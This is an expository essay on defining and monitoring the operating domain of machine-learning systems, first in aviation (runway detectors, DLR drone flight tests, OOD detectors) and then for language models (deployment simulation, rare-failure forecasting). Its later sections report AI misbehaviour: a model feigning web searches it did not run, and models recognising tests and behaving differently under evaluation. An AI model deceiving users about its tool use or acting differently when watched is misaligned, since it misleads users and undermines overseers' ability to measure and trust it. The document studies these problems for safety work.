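The method can also admit conditions that nobody sampled. In the vertical encounters, as in Stefani and colleagues' simulations, the other aircraft always flew level, so Christensen and colleagues left its vertical speed out of the calculation. The domain would therefore admit an encounter with a climbing aircraft as long as the other values looked ordinary. An engineer could have excluded that encounter, which would be novelty data, by writing "the other aircraft flies level".

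### Is a domain built from data circular?

If developers define the domain as the region around their data, the data will almost certainly cover it. Suppose they photograph only dry runways and count any similar image as inside the domain. The photographs then leave no part of the domain empty, and their proportions match the reference distribution because it came from the same photographs. The coverage tests described earlier would have no independent description of the domain to compare the data with.

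Describing a domain independently of the data can reveal training examples that fall outside it. Dario and colleagues checked the 12,212 synthetic training images of runways in LARD against written limits on the aircraft's position and attitude. Only 7,868 (64%) were within the limits. They removed the other 4,344, which showed approaches the detector was not meant to handle. If they had defined the domain from the images, every image would have been inside it and the problem would have gone unnoticed.

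Christensen and colleagues largely concede the objection. Their domain reflects where operational data are dense, so it includes unsafe conditions that someone recorded and leaves out valid ones that nobody did. They treat the domain as one piece of evidence in a larger safety case and say developers must separately establish safety within it.

Marking some examples as outside the domain helps define its boundary, but someone has to choose those examples. In one test, Christensen and colleagues excluded encounters in which the aircraft were within 300 feet vertically and no more than eight seconds from their closest approach. They built the domain from 20,000 records outside this region. It wrongly admitted 4.2% of new points from the excluded region, and only 0.55% after they added the 62,192 records from that region as outside examples. The convex hull admitted 54.7%. The method did well,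 but the exclusion came from a rule that people wrote in feet and seconds. Without that rule, the excluded records would have counted as inside the domain.

The objection is weaker when the records come from operations that were already safe for other reasons. Years of flights by human crews under existing rules are evidence about which conditions aircraft can handle, though they are not evidence that a new detector can handle the same conditions.

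A domain described in words can also follow the data, as the good-weather limit on the runway images partly did. But anyone who reads "good weather" can ask about fog, whereas a reader could learn very little from a domain defined by 20,000 kernels and a threshold of 0.99.

### Using both descriptions

Aviation guidance requires both descriptions. EASA has applicants trace the listed parameters to the system's domain and collect data to match. Objective DM-08 then requires a data verification step to confirm that both the domain and the data sets are appropriate. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) similarly argues that developers should sample data from a validated ODD, and that the system should pass the model only inputs that are inside the ODD and in-distribution.

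Comparing the two descriptions exposes errors in each. For the runway detector, it might work like this:

| Written domain | Collected images | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Allows light haze | None show haze | Collect some, or exclude haze |
| Excludes steep approaches | Some show steep approaches | Remove them, or widen the domain |
| Does not mention blur | Blur varies, and errors rise with it | Add a limit on blur |
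| Does not mention runway paint | All runways have the same paint | None, because the comparison shows no mismatch |

Comparing the two descriptions avoids circularity, because neither alone determines the other. It only partly addresses the York argument, since unusual paint would still go unnoticed. EASA does ask applicants to identify and characterise the regions of the ODD where the model's errors are high. This is a limited way of examining the model itself, and it works only for conditions in the test set.

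Attributes of the world are better for defining the boundary that pilots and regulators have to enforce, and developers can then check the data for gaps inside that boundary. But they can do this only where someone has recorded the relevant facts about each image. The LARD images come with the aircraft's position and attitude and an estimated time of day, but no information about weather or lighting. Dario and colleagues could therefore check the approach geometry, but not the written requirement for clear weather.

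## How can a running system tell that an input is outside its domain?

A running system can check a condition only if something on board measures it. EASA asks for both ODD monitoring, which checks the parameters listed in the ODD, and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which compares the input with the development data. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) have tried both on a drone.

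### DLR's flight tests

An air taxi must not land where someone is standing. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, tested a camera and neural network meant to find people on a landing pad. In October 2022 they flew a six-rotor drone twelve times at an airfield near Cochstedt in Germany, with mannequins in place of people. They had written one domain for the whole system and a narrower one for the network:

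| Parameter | System's domain | Network's domain |
|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 0 to 100 metres | 20 to 50 metres |
| Speed | 0 to 15 metres per second | 0 to 10 metres per second |
| Camera angle | −45 to 45 degrees | −10 to 10 degrees |

The ODD monitor took the speed and camera angle from flight sensors. It calculated the height above ground by subtracting the terrain elevation in a stored map from the satellite-navigation altitude. It also checked that the drone stayed inside a geofence, a virtual boundary that kept unfamiliar backgrounds such as streets and trees out of the camera's view.

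Six of the twelve flights broke at least one of the network's limits, for example by flying at 80 metres. Torens and colleagues labelled a random sample of 587 of the 6,993 images. Across all flights, 74% of the network's detections were correct, and it found 51% of the mannequins. For the images inside the ODD, these figures were 96% and 87%.

The improvement would have been smaller if fewer flights had broken the limits, so the 87% is more informative. Inside its domain, the network still missed about one mannequin in eight, and an ODD monitor cannot prevent those misses.

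### What each kind of monitor misses

For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 metres per second with the camera pointing straight down, so every parameter in the table had a permitted value. The OOD monitor computed four properties of each image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edge detail. The tape hardly changed the first three. The edge measure was never above 0.01 with the tape and never below 0.1 without it, so any threshold between those values would have caught the fault.

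The opposite case is a flight at 80 metres over the same concrete. A person covers only a quarter as many pixels as at 40 metres, but the image may be as bright and sharp as any in training. An altitude check detects this immediately, while the four image properties might not change much.

Dario and colleagues ran both kinds of monitor on a runway detector, and the OOD monitor used the same four image properties. The detector made a mistake on 20.2% of the test images. Their published rates imply that 3.3% of all images were mistakes that only the ODD monitor rejected, 2.8% were mistakes that only the OOD monitor rejected, and 1.3% were mistakes that both rejected. They then blurred or brightened the images or added noise to them. The ODD monitor could not detect these changes because the recorded position of the aircraft stayed the same.

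The two methods overlap. If the DLR team had listed the edge measure as a parameter with a written limit, the taped lens would have violated the ODD. The practical difference is that people write the limits for an ODD monitor, whereas an OOD detector gets its limits from the development data. Written limits are easier to verify, as long as the software uses the same ones as the document. DLR's *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2024) therefore generates the monitor's rules from a formal model of the ODD and checks them on log files. Torens and Gupta (2025), in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, also plan to use such a model to generate simulated test scenarios.

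Neither monitor is sure to catch novelty data, the inputs that a missing parameter would have excluded.

### How OOD detectors score an input

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector computes one number from each input and rejects the input if that number is on the wrong side of a threshold. The DLR team's image properties can be computed without the model, but most detectors in the research literature use the model's outputs or internal values.

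**Output confidence.** A classifier produces a raw score $z_k$ for each class and converts the scores to probabilities. The oldest detector of this kind uses the largest probability:

$$s(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

A classifier's softmax function converts its raw scores into probabilities, and a low top probability is treated as a sign that the input did not come from the same source as the training data. Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 give a top probability of about 0.94. Scores of 14, 11 and 10 give the same value, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The "energy" detector also takes their overall size into account by using $\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, where the $z_j$ are the raw scores. This is about 4.1 in the first case and 14.1 in the second.

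**Distance in the model's features.** Before its final step, a network represents each input as a list of numbers, its features. Developers calculate the average features $\mu_c$ of each class in the training data, and how the features vary around those averages (the matrix $\Sigma$). The Mahalanobis distance of a new input with features $h(x)$ is

$$D(x) = \min_c\, (h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c).$$

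The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the average of the training data, relative to normal variation. If the features vary independently, a deviation of 6 in a feature with a standard deviation of 2 adds $(6/2)^2 = 9$ to the squared distance, while a deviation of 2 in a feature with a standard deviation of 0.5 adds 16. Related methods measure the distance to the nearest training examples, or draw boxes around the training features and reject anything outside them.

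**Density and reconstruction.** A generative model can learn a probability density $p(x)$ over inputs, and the detector rejects inputs with low density. An autoencoder compresses an image $x$ to a short code and rebuilds it as $\hat{x}$. The detector rejects images with a large reconstruction error $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$, on the theory that a network trained to rebuild images of runways will be bad at rebuilding anything else.

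**Disagreement.** Developers train several models on the same data from different random starting points. The score is the entropy $H$ of their average prediction minus the average of their separate entropies:

$$I(x) = H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m).$$

Suppose one model gives a probability of 1 that an image shows a runway and another gives 0. Their average prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of one bit, while each model's prediction has an entropy of zero. The disagreement is the difference, one bit. If both models give 0.5, the disagreement is zero. Disagreement therefore separates inputs on which the models have learned different things from inputs that are ambiguous.

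### Why a density model can prefer foreign images

*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that density is the best possible detector if out-of-domain inputs are spread uniformly over all possible inputs. Density looks like the most principled of these scores, but in practice out-of-domain inputs are not spread uniformly, and density can give strange results.

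Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a density model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means higher density. The figure was 3.46 for new CIFAR-10 images and only 2.39 for the house numbers. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. A detector that rejected low-density inputs would therefore have accepted the house numbers and rejected the CIFAR-10 images.

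Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect partly to variance. The house numbers vary less than the CIFAR-10 images around a similar average. A simple case shows why this matters. Suppose each of an image's $d$ numbers follows an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then

$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{d} x_k^2 + \text{constant}.$$

The density is highest for an image of all zeros, which is a flat grey. But that image is foreign in any ordinary sense because, with 3,072 numbers per image, almost all random images from this distribution lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ from it. Foreign images with half the normal variation would also have a higher density than familiar ones.

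A model can assign a high density to simple images from outside its training distribution and yet never generate such images. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) attributes this to the very small volume of the region around them, since probability is density times volume. It proposes estimating how many independent directions the data vary in around each image, and using that estimate alongside the density.

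An alternative is to reject densities that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) tried this on groups of images. The method failed for a model trained on celebrity faces, because the model gave CIFAR-10 images much the same densities as the faces. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, disturbs each input before measuring its density, with larger disturbances for inputs that are less similar to a stored set of familiar images. This restores the expected order on standard tests, but detection then depends partly on the stored images.

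### Current benchmark results

Researchers usually set the threshold so that a detector accepts 95% of familiar images, and then count how many foreign images it also accepts. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, did this for 21 detectors. The familiar images came from ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For the most accurate of the eight classifiers they tested, these are the results of whichever detector did best on each foreign set:

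| Foreign images | Share the best detector missed |
|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% |
| NINCO, a set checked by hand | 16.9% |
| IN1k-OOD, the hardest of the older sets | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

Fi-ImageNet-1k consists of 655 images from ImageNet-1k that belong to none of its classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, that the original labellers had called an electric ray. Every image had already misled people, so the set is harder than what most cameras will encounter. But the results also overstate how well detection would work in practice, because nobody would know in advance which detector to choose.

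The choice of detector can matter a great deal. In *SABRE* (2026), the energy detector scored 98.5 on a test with nature photographs but 43.6 on one with images of human tissue. Guessing would score 50, so on the tissue test the detector tended to rate familiar images as stranger than unfamiliar ones. Mahalanobis distance did better on the tissue images. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) compared nearly 40 methods and found that all of them struggled once they also had to accept harmless variations of familiar images. A detector for a runway camera has to accept such variations because the light changes throughout the day.

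Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that match images to words, which can compare an image with the names of the familiar classes and with a list of other things it might show. The best model missed 51% of the foreign images when a language model had written the list, but only 6% when the list contained the correct names. The model therefore had most of the information it needed to recognise the foreign images, but somebody had to know what to put on the list. Developers who write an ODD can likewise miss parameters they don't know to look for.

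### Theoretical limits

Ordinary learning theory offers guarantees that hold for any distribution. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that out-of-distribution (OOD) detection can have no such guarantee, because the training data contain no OOD examples. They conclude that no detector should be expected to work everywhere. If in-distribution and OOD inputs overlap, for example when an instrument gives the same readings on a hot day and a cold day, no amount of in-distribution data solves the problem in general. Detection can be impossible to learn even without overlap.

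Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They confirm that a lack of overlap is not enough, since foreign inputs could lie in any gap between the familiar examples. But if every foreign input is more than a distance $\tau$ from every possible familiar one, a detector that accepts only inputs within $\tau$ of a training example never accepts a foreign input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as the training data grow. They get similar results for data with a sufficiently smooth density.

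These conditions help explain why detectors do well on plants and badly on classes that closely resemble familiar ones. A detector would need a tiny $\tau$ to flag a runway with unfamiliar paint, and developers would then need an enormous number of images to cover the domain.

### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that better scores will not fix these failures. A classifier's confidence reflects how sure it is about which familiar class to choose. It may be unsure about an ordinary photograph that contains two objects, and a classifier trained on cats and dogs may be sure about an aeroplane that shares some feature with cats but not dogs. Feature distance has a related weakness. When they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, the features of cats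 and dogs overlapped because training had not required the network to tell them apart. Mahalanobis distance gave an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

One experiment tested how much the choice of score matters by training a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and foreign images, which no real detector could do. Even with the largest network tested, the classifier could not fully separate ImageNet from a set of similar foreign images. Keeping only the most useful features improved detection with Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average, but those features differed for each foreign set.

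The usual improvements have their own problems:

- Disagreement among models shrinks as they get more familiar data, even on foreign inputs. In a test with an approximate version of this method, detection got worse as the training set grew.
- Density shows how common an input is among familiar data, while a detector also needs to know how common it is among foreign data. Li and colleagues found that deliberately making a density model fit the familiar data less well could improve detection.
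- Training on foreign examples helps mainly with similar ones. A network that had seen cups and skyscrapers as foreign could reject bottles and cans but had trouble with hamsters and mice.

The argument is convincing for detectors that depend on the monitored model. It applies less to detectors like the DLR edge measure, which doesn't use the network's features and was enough to reveal the tape. However, that measure detects only one kind of fault and wouldn't detect a dog.

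In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) had already questioned the goal of OOD detection, pointing out that a model can still be right about an unfamiliar input. Their example is a classifier that is right on 93.7% of ordinary images, 80.4% of somewhat brightened ones and 37.9% of very bright ones. If the somewhat brightened images count as OOD, a perfect OOD detector discards about four right answers for every wrong one, and it still accepts all the mistakes on ordinary images.

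The two criticisms conflict over images that are ambiguous but familiar. Li and colleagues fault confidence scores for rejecting these images, while Guérin and colleagues would often want to reject them because the model may well be wrong about them. Guérin and colleagues' target seems better for a safety monitor, and developers can also measure success at it by checking which of the model's errors the monitor rejects.

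Dario and colleagues did this for runways, and added a third monitor that checked for unusual values inside the network. Together, the three monitors rejected 48% of the images on which the detector was wrong. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have removed 41% of these errors. The monitors also rejected many images on which the detector was right, amounting to 31% of all images. Among the images they accepted, the error rate was still 17.7%, against 20.2% with no monitor. Only the third monitor did much better than chance on its own, removing nearly twice as many errors as random rejection.

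The OOD monitor was much more useful on damaged images. It rejected every image with medium or heavy defocus blur, where the detector made errors in 42% and 62% of cases, respectively. But it also rejected nearly all images with light noise, and the detector was right on 68% of those. With a medium "frosted glass" effect, the monitor rejected only about a sixth of the images the detector got wrong.

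*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more direct check on the model, a monitor that discards a prediction if the network's internal representation lacks the meaningful features that its final step normally uses. A prediction could fail this test even if the image is sharp and looks ordinary and the network assigns it high confidence.

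### Rare events and false alarms

Even a much better detector would raise mostly false alarms if foreign inputs were rare. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a detector catches 95% of foreign frames and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones. The camera takes 30 frames a second, and one frame in 10,000 is foreign. An hour of video has 108,000 frames, of which about 11 are foreign. The detector catches about 10 of them and wrongly flags about 5,400 normal frames. If $\pi$ is the share of foreign frames, $t$ the share of them that the detector catches and $f$ the share of normal frames it flags, the share of alarms that are real is

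$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{0.0001 \times 0.95}{0.0001 \times 0.95 + 0.9999 \times 0.05} \approx 0.2\%.$$

A pilot who got 90 false warnings a minute would switch the system off. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag no more than about one normal frame in 10,500. Benchmarks that accept 95% of familiar images have a 5% false-alarm rate, so their results are of little use for predicting how a detector would perform at a rate that low.

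Filtering over time can reduce false alarms. Suppose the system raises an alarm only after five flagged frames in a row. If false flags were independent, they would trigger a false alarm about once every 30 hours. A lasting fault such as a smeared lens would still trigger the alarm after about six frames on average, or a fifth of a second.

However, successive frames are not independent. If low sun causes false flags for ten seconds at a time, the same 5,400 false flags arrive in 18 streaks an hour, and the filter stops none of them. The filter would also discard flags on foreign frames that came one at a time, so it works best when false flags are scattered and real problems span successive frames.

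### What to do after an alarm

In the DLR design, a warning light comes on when the monitor rejects an image, and a counter shows how many images it has rejected in total and in the last 30 seconds. The pilot sees the camera image throughout and decides whether to abort. The prototype was not connected to the autopilot. For an automated landing, Torens and colleagues suggest ignoring the network's output after a violation, disabling the landing and handing control to a pilot. An air taxi could also fly to another pad, or hover and check again.

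EASA's guidance similarly describes shutting out the ML constituent and switching to a backup. One open question is whether the constituent may be used again once conditions return to normal. If it may, the system could switch back and forth several times a minute when the aircraft is near a limit. Designers can prevent this by setting different limits for leaving and returning, such as switching the network off above 50 metres and on again only below 45. They can also have the system warn the pilot before the aircraft reaches the limit. An early warning is easier to give for altitude, which changes gradually, than for an OOD score, which can jump from one frame to the next.

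A false alarm is safe only if the system still has a safe alternative. An air taxi that rejects one landing pad after another will eventually run low on battery. The alternative also has to work in the conditions that set off the alarm. If the lens is covered in tape, a pilot who takes over with only the camera image sees the same blurred picture that the network received.

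## What could serve as the reference distribution for a language model?

A drone's camera network and a runway detector each have one task, which limits what their cameras will record. General-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have no single task that limits the requests they receive. But a claim like "the model gives harmful advice in one reply in 10,000" is only meaningful relative to a distribution of requests.

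### The aviation steps for a general-purpose model

EASA's process starts with parameters. For text, software can determine the length of a request, its language, the number of earlier turns in the conversation and the tools the model may use, such as web search. These parameters are poor predictors of whether the answer will be right. The subject, the difficulty and the user's purpose matter more, but they take judgement to assess, as "light haze" does in an image.

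The next step is to set ranges. Usually the only firm limit is the context window, the most text the model can process at once. Any sequence of tokens that fits is a permitted input. A provider's usage policy forbids some requests, but they stay in the domain because people send them anyway and the model has to refuse them.

In aviation, developers define the domain and then write requirements for the data. Developers of a general-purpose language model gather most of their text before anyone knows what users will ask, and many uses emerge only after release. So they can't show that they chose the data to fit a domain.

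Coverage is at least as hard. Dividing requests into 50 languages, 200 subjects, ten kinds of task and five lengths would produce 500,000 categories. Supporting a 1% limit on the error rate in each would take about 150 million graded answers in total, all without an error. The categories would still be crude, since "medical questions in Swahili" includes both a query about a cold and one about chemotherapy doses.

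The last step, monitoring, has conflicting aims. An out-of-distribution detector would reject unfamiliar requests, such as one for help with a programming library released last week, but people value language models largely because they can handle such requests.

### Three candidates

The training corpus is the most literal counterpart of aviation's development data. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens of mostly English text. But a corpus consists mainly of documents, while users send requests, and how often a subject appears on the web need not match how often people ask about it. As a result, the generalisation bounds for GPT-2 and Gemma limit how badly a model predicts the next token of a text, but they don't directly limit how often it gives dangerous advice.

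Public collections of conversations are closer to actual use. WildChat contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) explains that WildChat's creators offered people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish the transcripts. People who know that strangers may read their messages probably leave out some more private or embarrassing requests. The conversations also come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and contain little of the tool use that is now common.

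A provider's own usage records are the best match for how its model is used. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Even this sample excluded business customers, software that calls the model directly, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. Outsiders cannot check the records, so a regulator would have to rely on the provider or negotiate access.

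### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues use these records to test a model before its release, in a method they call deployment simulation. They pick random user messages from conversations with the current model and keep each conversation up to that point. The new model then writes the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing hateful content or deceiving the user about its use of tools. After release, the same grader measures the rates of misbehaviour in real traffic, so the developers can compare them with the rates forecast by the simulation.

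Let $e_c(X,h)$ be the probability that the new model $X$ commits misbehaviour $c$ after a conversation $h$, and let $D_Y(h)$ be the share of such conversations in the current model's traffic. The forecast estimates

$$\sum_h D_Y(h)\, e_c(X,h).$$

The rate after release is the same sum with $D_X$, the new model's own traffic, in place of $D_Y$. The sum is a weighted average, as in the runway example, but over conversations instead of positions in the approach cone. The reference distribution is now explicit, and the main assumption is that it will change little when the new model replaces the old one.

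OpenAI's usual tests include "challenging prompts", real requests that made earlier models misbehave. The table compares the two methods for four changes between versions of GPT-5:

| Misbehaviour and versions | In use, per 100,000 replies | Simulated, per 100,000 replies | On challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism, GPT-5 to 5.1 | 0.1 → 2.0 | 0.7 → 1.3 | 0% → 0% |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to 5.1 | 35.2 → 19.7 | 26.1 → 14.3 | 1.8% → 4.1% |
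| Hate, GPT-5.1 to 5.2 | 38.0 → 17.8 | 37.9 → 27.6 | 15.9% → 2.1% |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to 5.2 | 53.0 → 88.7 | 56.2 → 37.8 | 6.6% → 3.9% |

In the second row, the failure rate on challenging prompts more than doubled while the rate in use fell by almost half. Like test images from the edge of the approach cone, challenging prompts can expose a weakness, but their failure rate is not a good estimate of the rate in ordinary use. The simulation can also predict the wrong direction, as it did in the last row. But where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts.

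For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with a simpler forecast, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation did better for only 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better. The simulation seems most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also when developers most need a forecast.

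The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Most of the largest errors remained, so the replay software, including its imperfect copies of the tools, had caused them. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Conversations from the recent past are therefore a reasonable reference distribution when successive models are this similar.

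WildChat did surprisingly well as a substitute. Forecasts from 100,000 of its conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private records. In 64% of cases, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better. These results may overstate its value as a substitute, since its conversations came from ChatGPT and the models tested were ChatGPT's successors.

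OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) now lists deployment simulation as one of its measurements, alongside fixed tests and deliberate attempts to provoke failures. The other methods are needed because a random sample misses rare events. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that they would notice any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in their audit of about 700,000 replies. To be nearly certain to appear that often, a misbehaviour had to be common enough to appear about 20 times on average, or in about 0.003% of replies. If a model gave a billion replies a day (an invented figure), a misbehaviour just below that threshold would occur more than 28,000 times daily.

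### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

The rule of three puts a ceiling on the rate of an unseen failure, but it takes no account of how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use exactly that information. A language model's answers vary, so a request that it refuses 99 times may get a harmful answer on the hundredth. Jones and colleagues call the chance of the harmful answer the request's elicitation probability $p$, and convert it to a score

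$$\psi = -\log(-\log p).$$

If $S(\psi)$ is the share of requests that score above $\psi$, extreme value theory suggests that for the highest scores

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in a test and extend it to larger numbers of requests. Each tenfold increase in the number of requests divides the worst request's $-\log p$ by a constant factor. As an invented example, suppose this factor is two. If the worst request in 100 has $-\log p = 8$, its elicitation probability is 0.03%. The probability is then 1.8% for the worst in 1,000, 14% for the worst in 10,000 and 37% for the worst in 100,000. A test of 1,000 requests might therefore produce no harmful answers and still provide evidence that a larger set would contain a request that often elicits one.

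Jones and colleagues tested this method mainly on Anthropic's Claude models. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Forecasts made from samples of 900 requests came within a factor of ten of the true worst-case probability among 90,000 requests 86% of the time. Across a wider range of sample sizes, the figure was 72%, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If those last two figures describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

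They also forecast the probability of at least one harmful answer among $n$ requests,

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-p_i).$$

The chance that at least one request succeeds can be high even if every request is nearly safe. With 100,000 independent requests that each have a one in 100,000 chance of success, it is about 63%.

All these forecasts assume that test requests and later requests come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because the same generator produced both. Jones and colleagues hope that past requests will represent future ones for many kinds of risk, but they acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people put new models to new uses.

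The forecast may be wrong even when the test inputs come from the right distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to WildChat messages marked as toxic, with the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word as the risk. They divided the messages at random, so the test and deployment inputs came from the same distribution, but the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. The line can fail because the highest scores curve away from it, or because the test lacks a rare kind of input. In a second experiment, 0.32% of the prompts belonged to an especially effective kind. A test of 44 prompts had roughly an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 891 had a 94% chance of containing at least one.

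This is Koopman's problem of many kinds of surprise, with text instead of traffic. Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that its worst results continue the line, which cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in that experiment. They also prove that two distributions can be as close as one likes by the usual measures and still differ greatly in their worst cases, given enough inputs. A data set that passes a test of its proportions could therefore still mislead developers about the worst request in a billion.

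Other work reduces the number of samples needed to measure $p$ for a single request when harmful answers are rare. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrects for the difference. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer one time in ten, and the original is 10,000 times less likely to give it, the original's rate is one in 100,000. Developers still need to know how often such requests arrive.

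### Why last month's usage may not describe next month's

The way people use a language model shifts with world events, the school year and new connections to other software, whereas runways and weather patterns change slowly. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during a single model's deployment than between one model and the next. Changes to the provider's standing instructions to the model may explain part of this variation. Williams and colleagues had drawn their conversations from a long period, and concluded that the most recent traffic might have been a better choice.

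Some of the drift comes from the model itself. When a new version can write a whole program instead of a short function, people start asking for whole programs. The old records contain few such requests, and the least-tested failures probably occur on them. Williams and colleagues therefore do not claim that their results would hold after a large jump in what models can do.

Long conversations raise a different problem, because their turns are not independent. A misunderstanding in the third reply may spoil the next twenty. Suppose 10 replies in 100,000 are harmful and every conversation has 50 replies. If the harmful replies occur independently, about 0.5% of conversations contain one. If they come in runs of 25, only 0.02% of conversations do, but each of those users receives 25 harmful replies in a row. The rate per reply is the same in both cases, but the second pattern is arguably much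 worse for someone in a mental health crisis.

The reference distribution also depends on which turns are sampled. Williams and colleagues sampled user messages uniformly from the private records, so long conversations counted for more, but they used only the last reply from each WildChat conversation, so every conversation counted equally. In both cases, the earlier replies came from an older model. The new model might have answered the first message differently, and the user would then have written something else. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

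For agents, models that carry out tasks by using tools, this effect can dominate. Let $h_t$ be everything the agent has received and done before step $t$, $a_t$ its next action and $o_t$ the result. The probability of a whole run is

$$P = p(h_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; q(o_t \mid h_t, a_t),$$

where $\pi$ is the model and $q$ describes how its surroundings respond. The user supplies only the opening request $h_0$. Everything after that depends partly on the model, so two agents with identical requests have different input distributions. If a new agent has a 1% chance at each step of doing something that the old one didn't, only 37% of runs still follow the recorded path after 100 steps. Collision-avoidance advice also changes the inputs that follow, but there physics predicts the result.

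Developers cannot safely test an unreleased agent on live systems, because the test could cause the harm it was meant to predict. OpenAI instead has a language model simulate the agent's tools. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 programming tasks by the company's own staff. They gave the simulator the original run, a copy of the code from that time, past tool results and read-only access to network services. Another model, asked to tell real runs from simulated ones, mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of these resources. A rate of 50% would mean that the model could find no difference.

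That test is a working version of the distribution discriminator in EASA's guidance, but its result is only as strong as the discriminator. Williams and colleagues refined the imitator's instructions against the discriminator over eight rounds and also strengthened the discriminator. The imitator and discriminator both used GPT-5.4, and a difference that GPT-5.4 cannot detect might still affect a later agent.

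### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a runway detector, a language model may respond to the fact that an input is part of a test. In aviation's terms, "this looks like a test" is a missing parameter that has one value in the tests and usually another in service. Collecting more test data with the same value cannot reveal the error, as with air temperature in the takeoff example.

Most tests are easy to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, often because of cues such as exam-style questions. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests. Replayed conversations were much closer to real ones, with rates within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations on all three of the researchers' measures of test recognition.

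If a model suspects a test in most test cases, few cases remain to show how it behaves when it doesn't. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that it suspects a test in 950 of 1,000 cases. Even if it behaved perfectly in the other 50, they would support only a failure rate below about 6% when it doesn't suspect a test. Williams and colleagues looked for such suspicion partly in the model's written reasoning, and this kind of check may become less reliable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

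A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave differently, and the evidence is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared OpenAI agents in safety tests and in similar real situations, where the agents encountered warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Giving it a correct description of what the test measured improved its results, while a wrong description worsened them.

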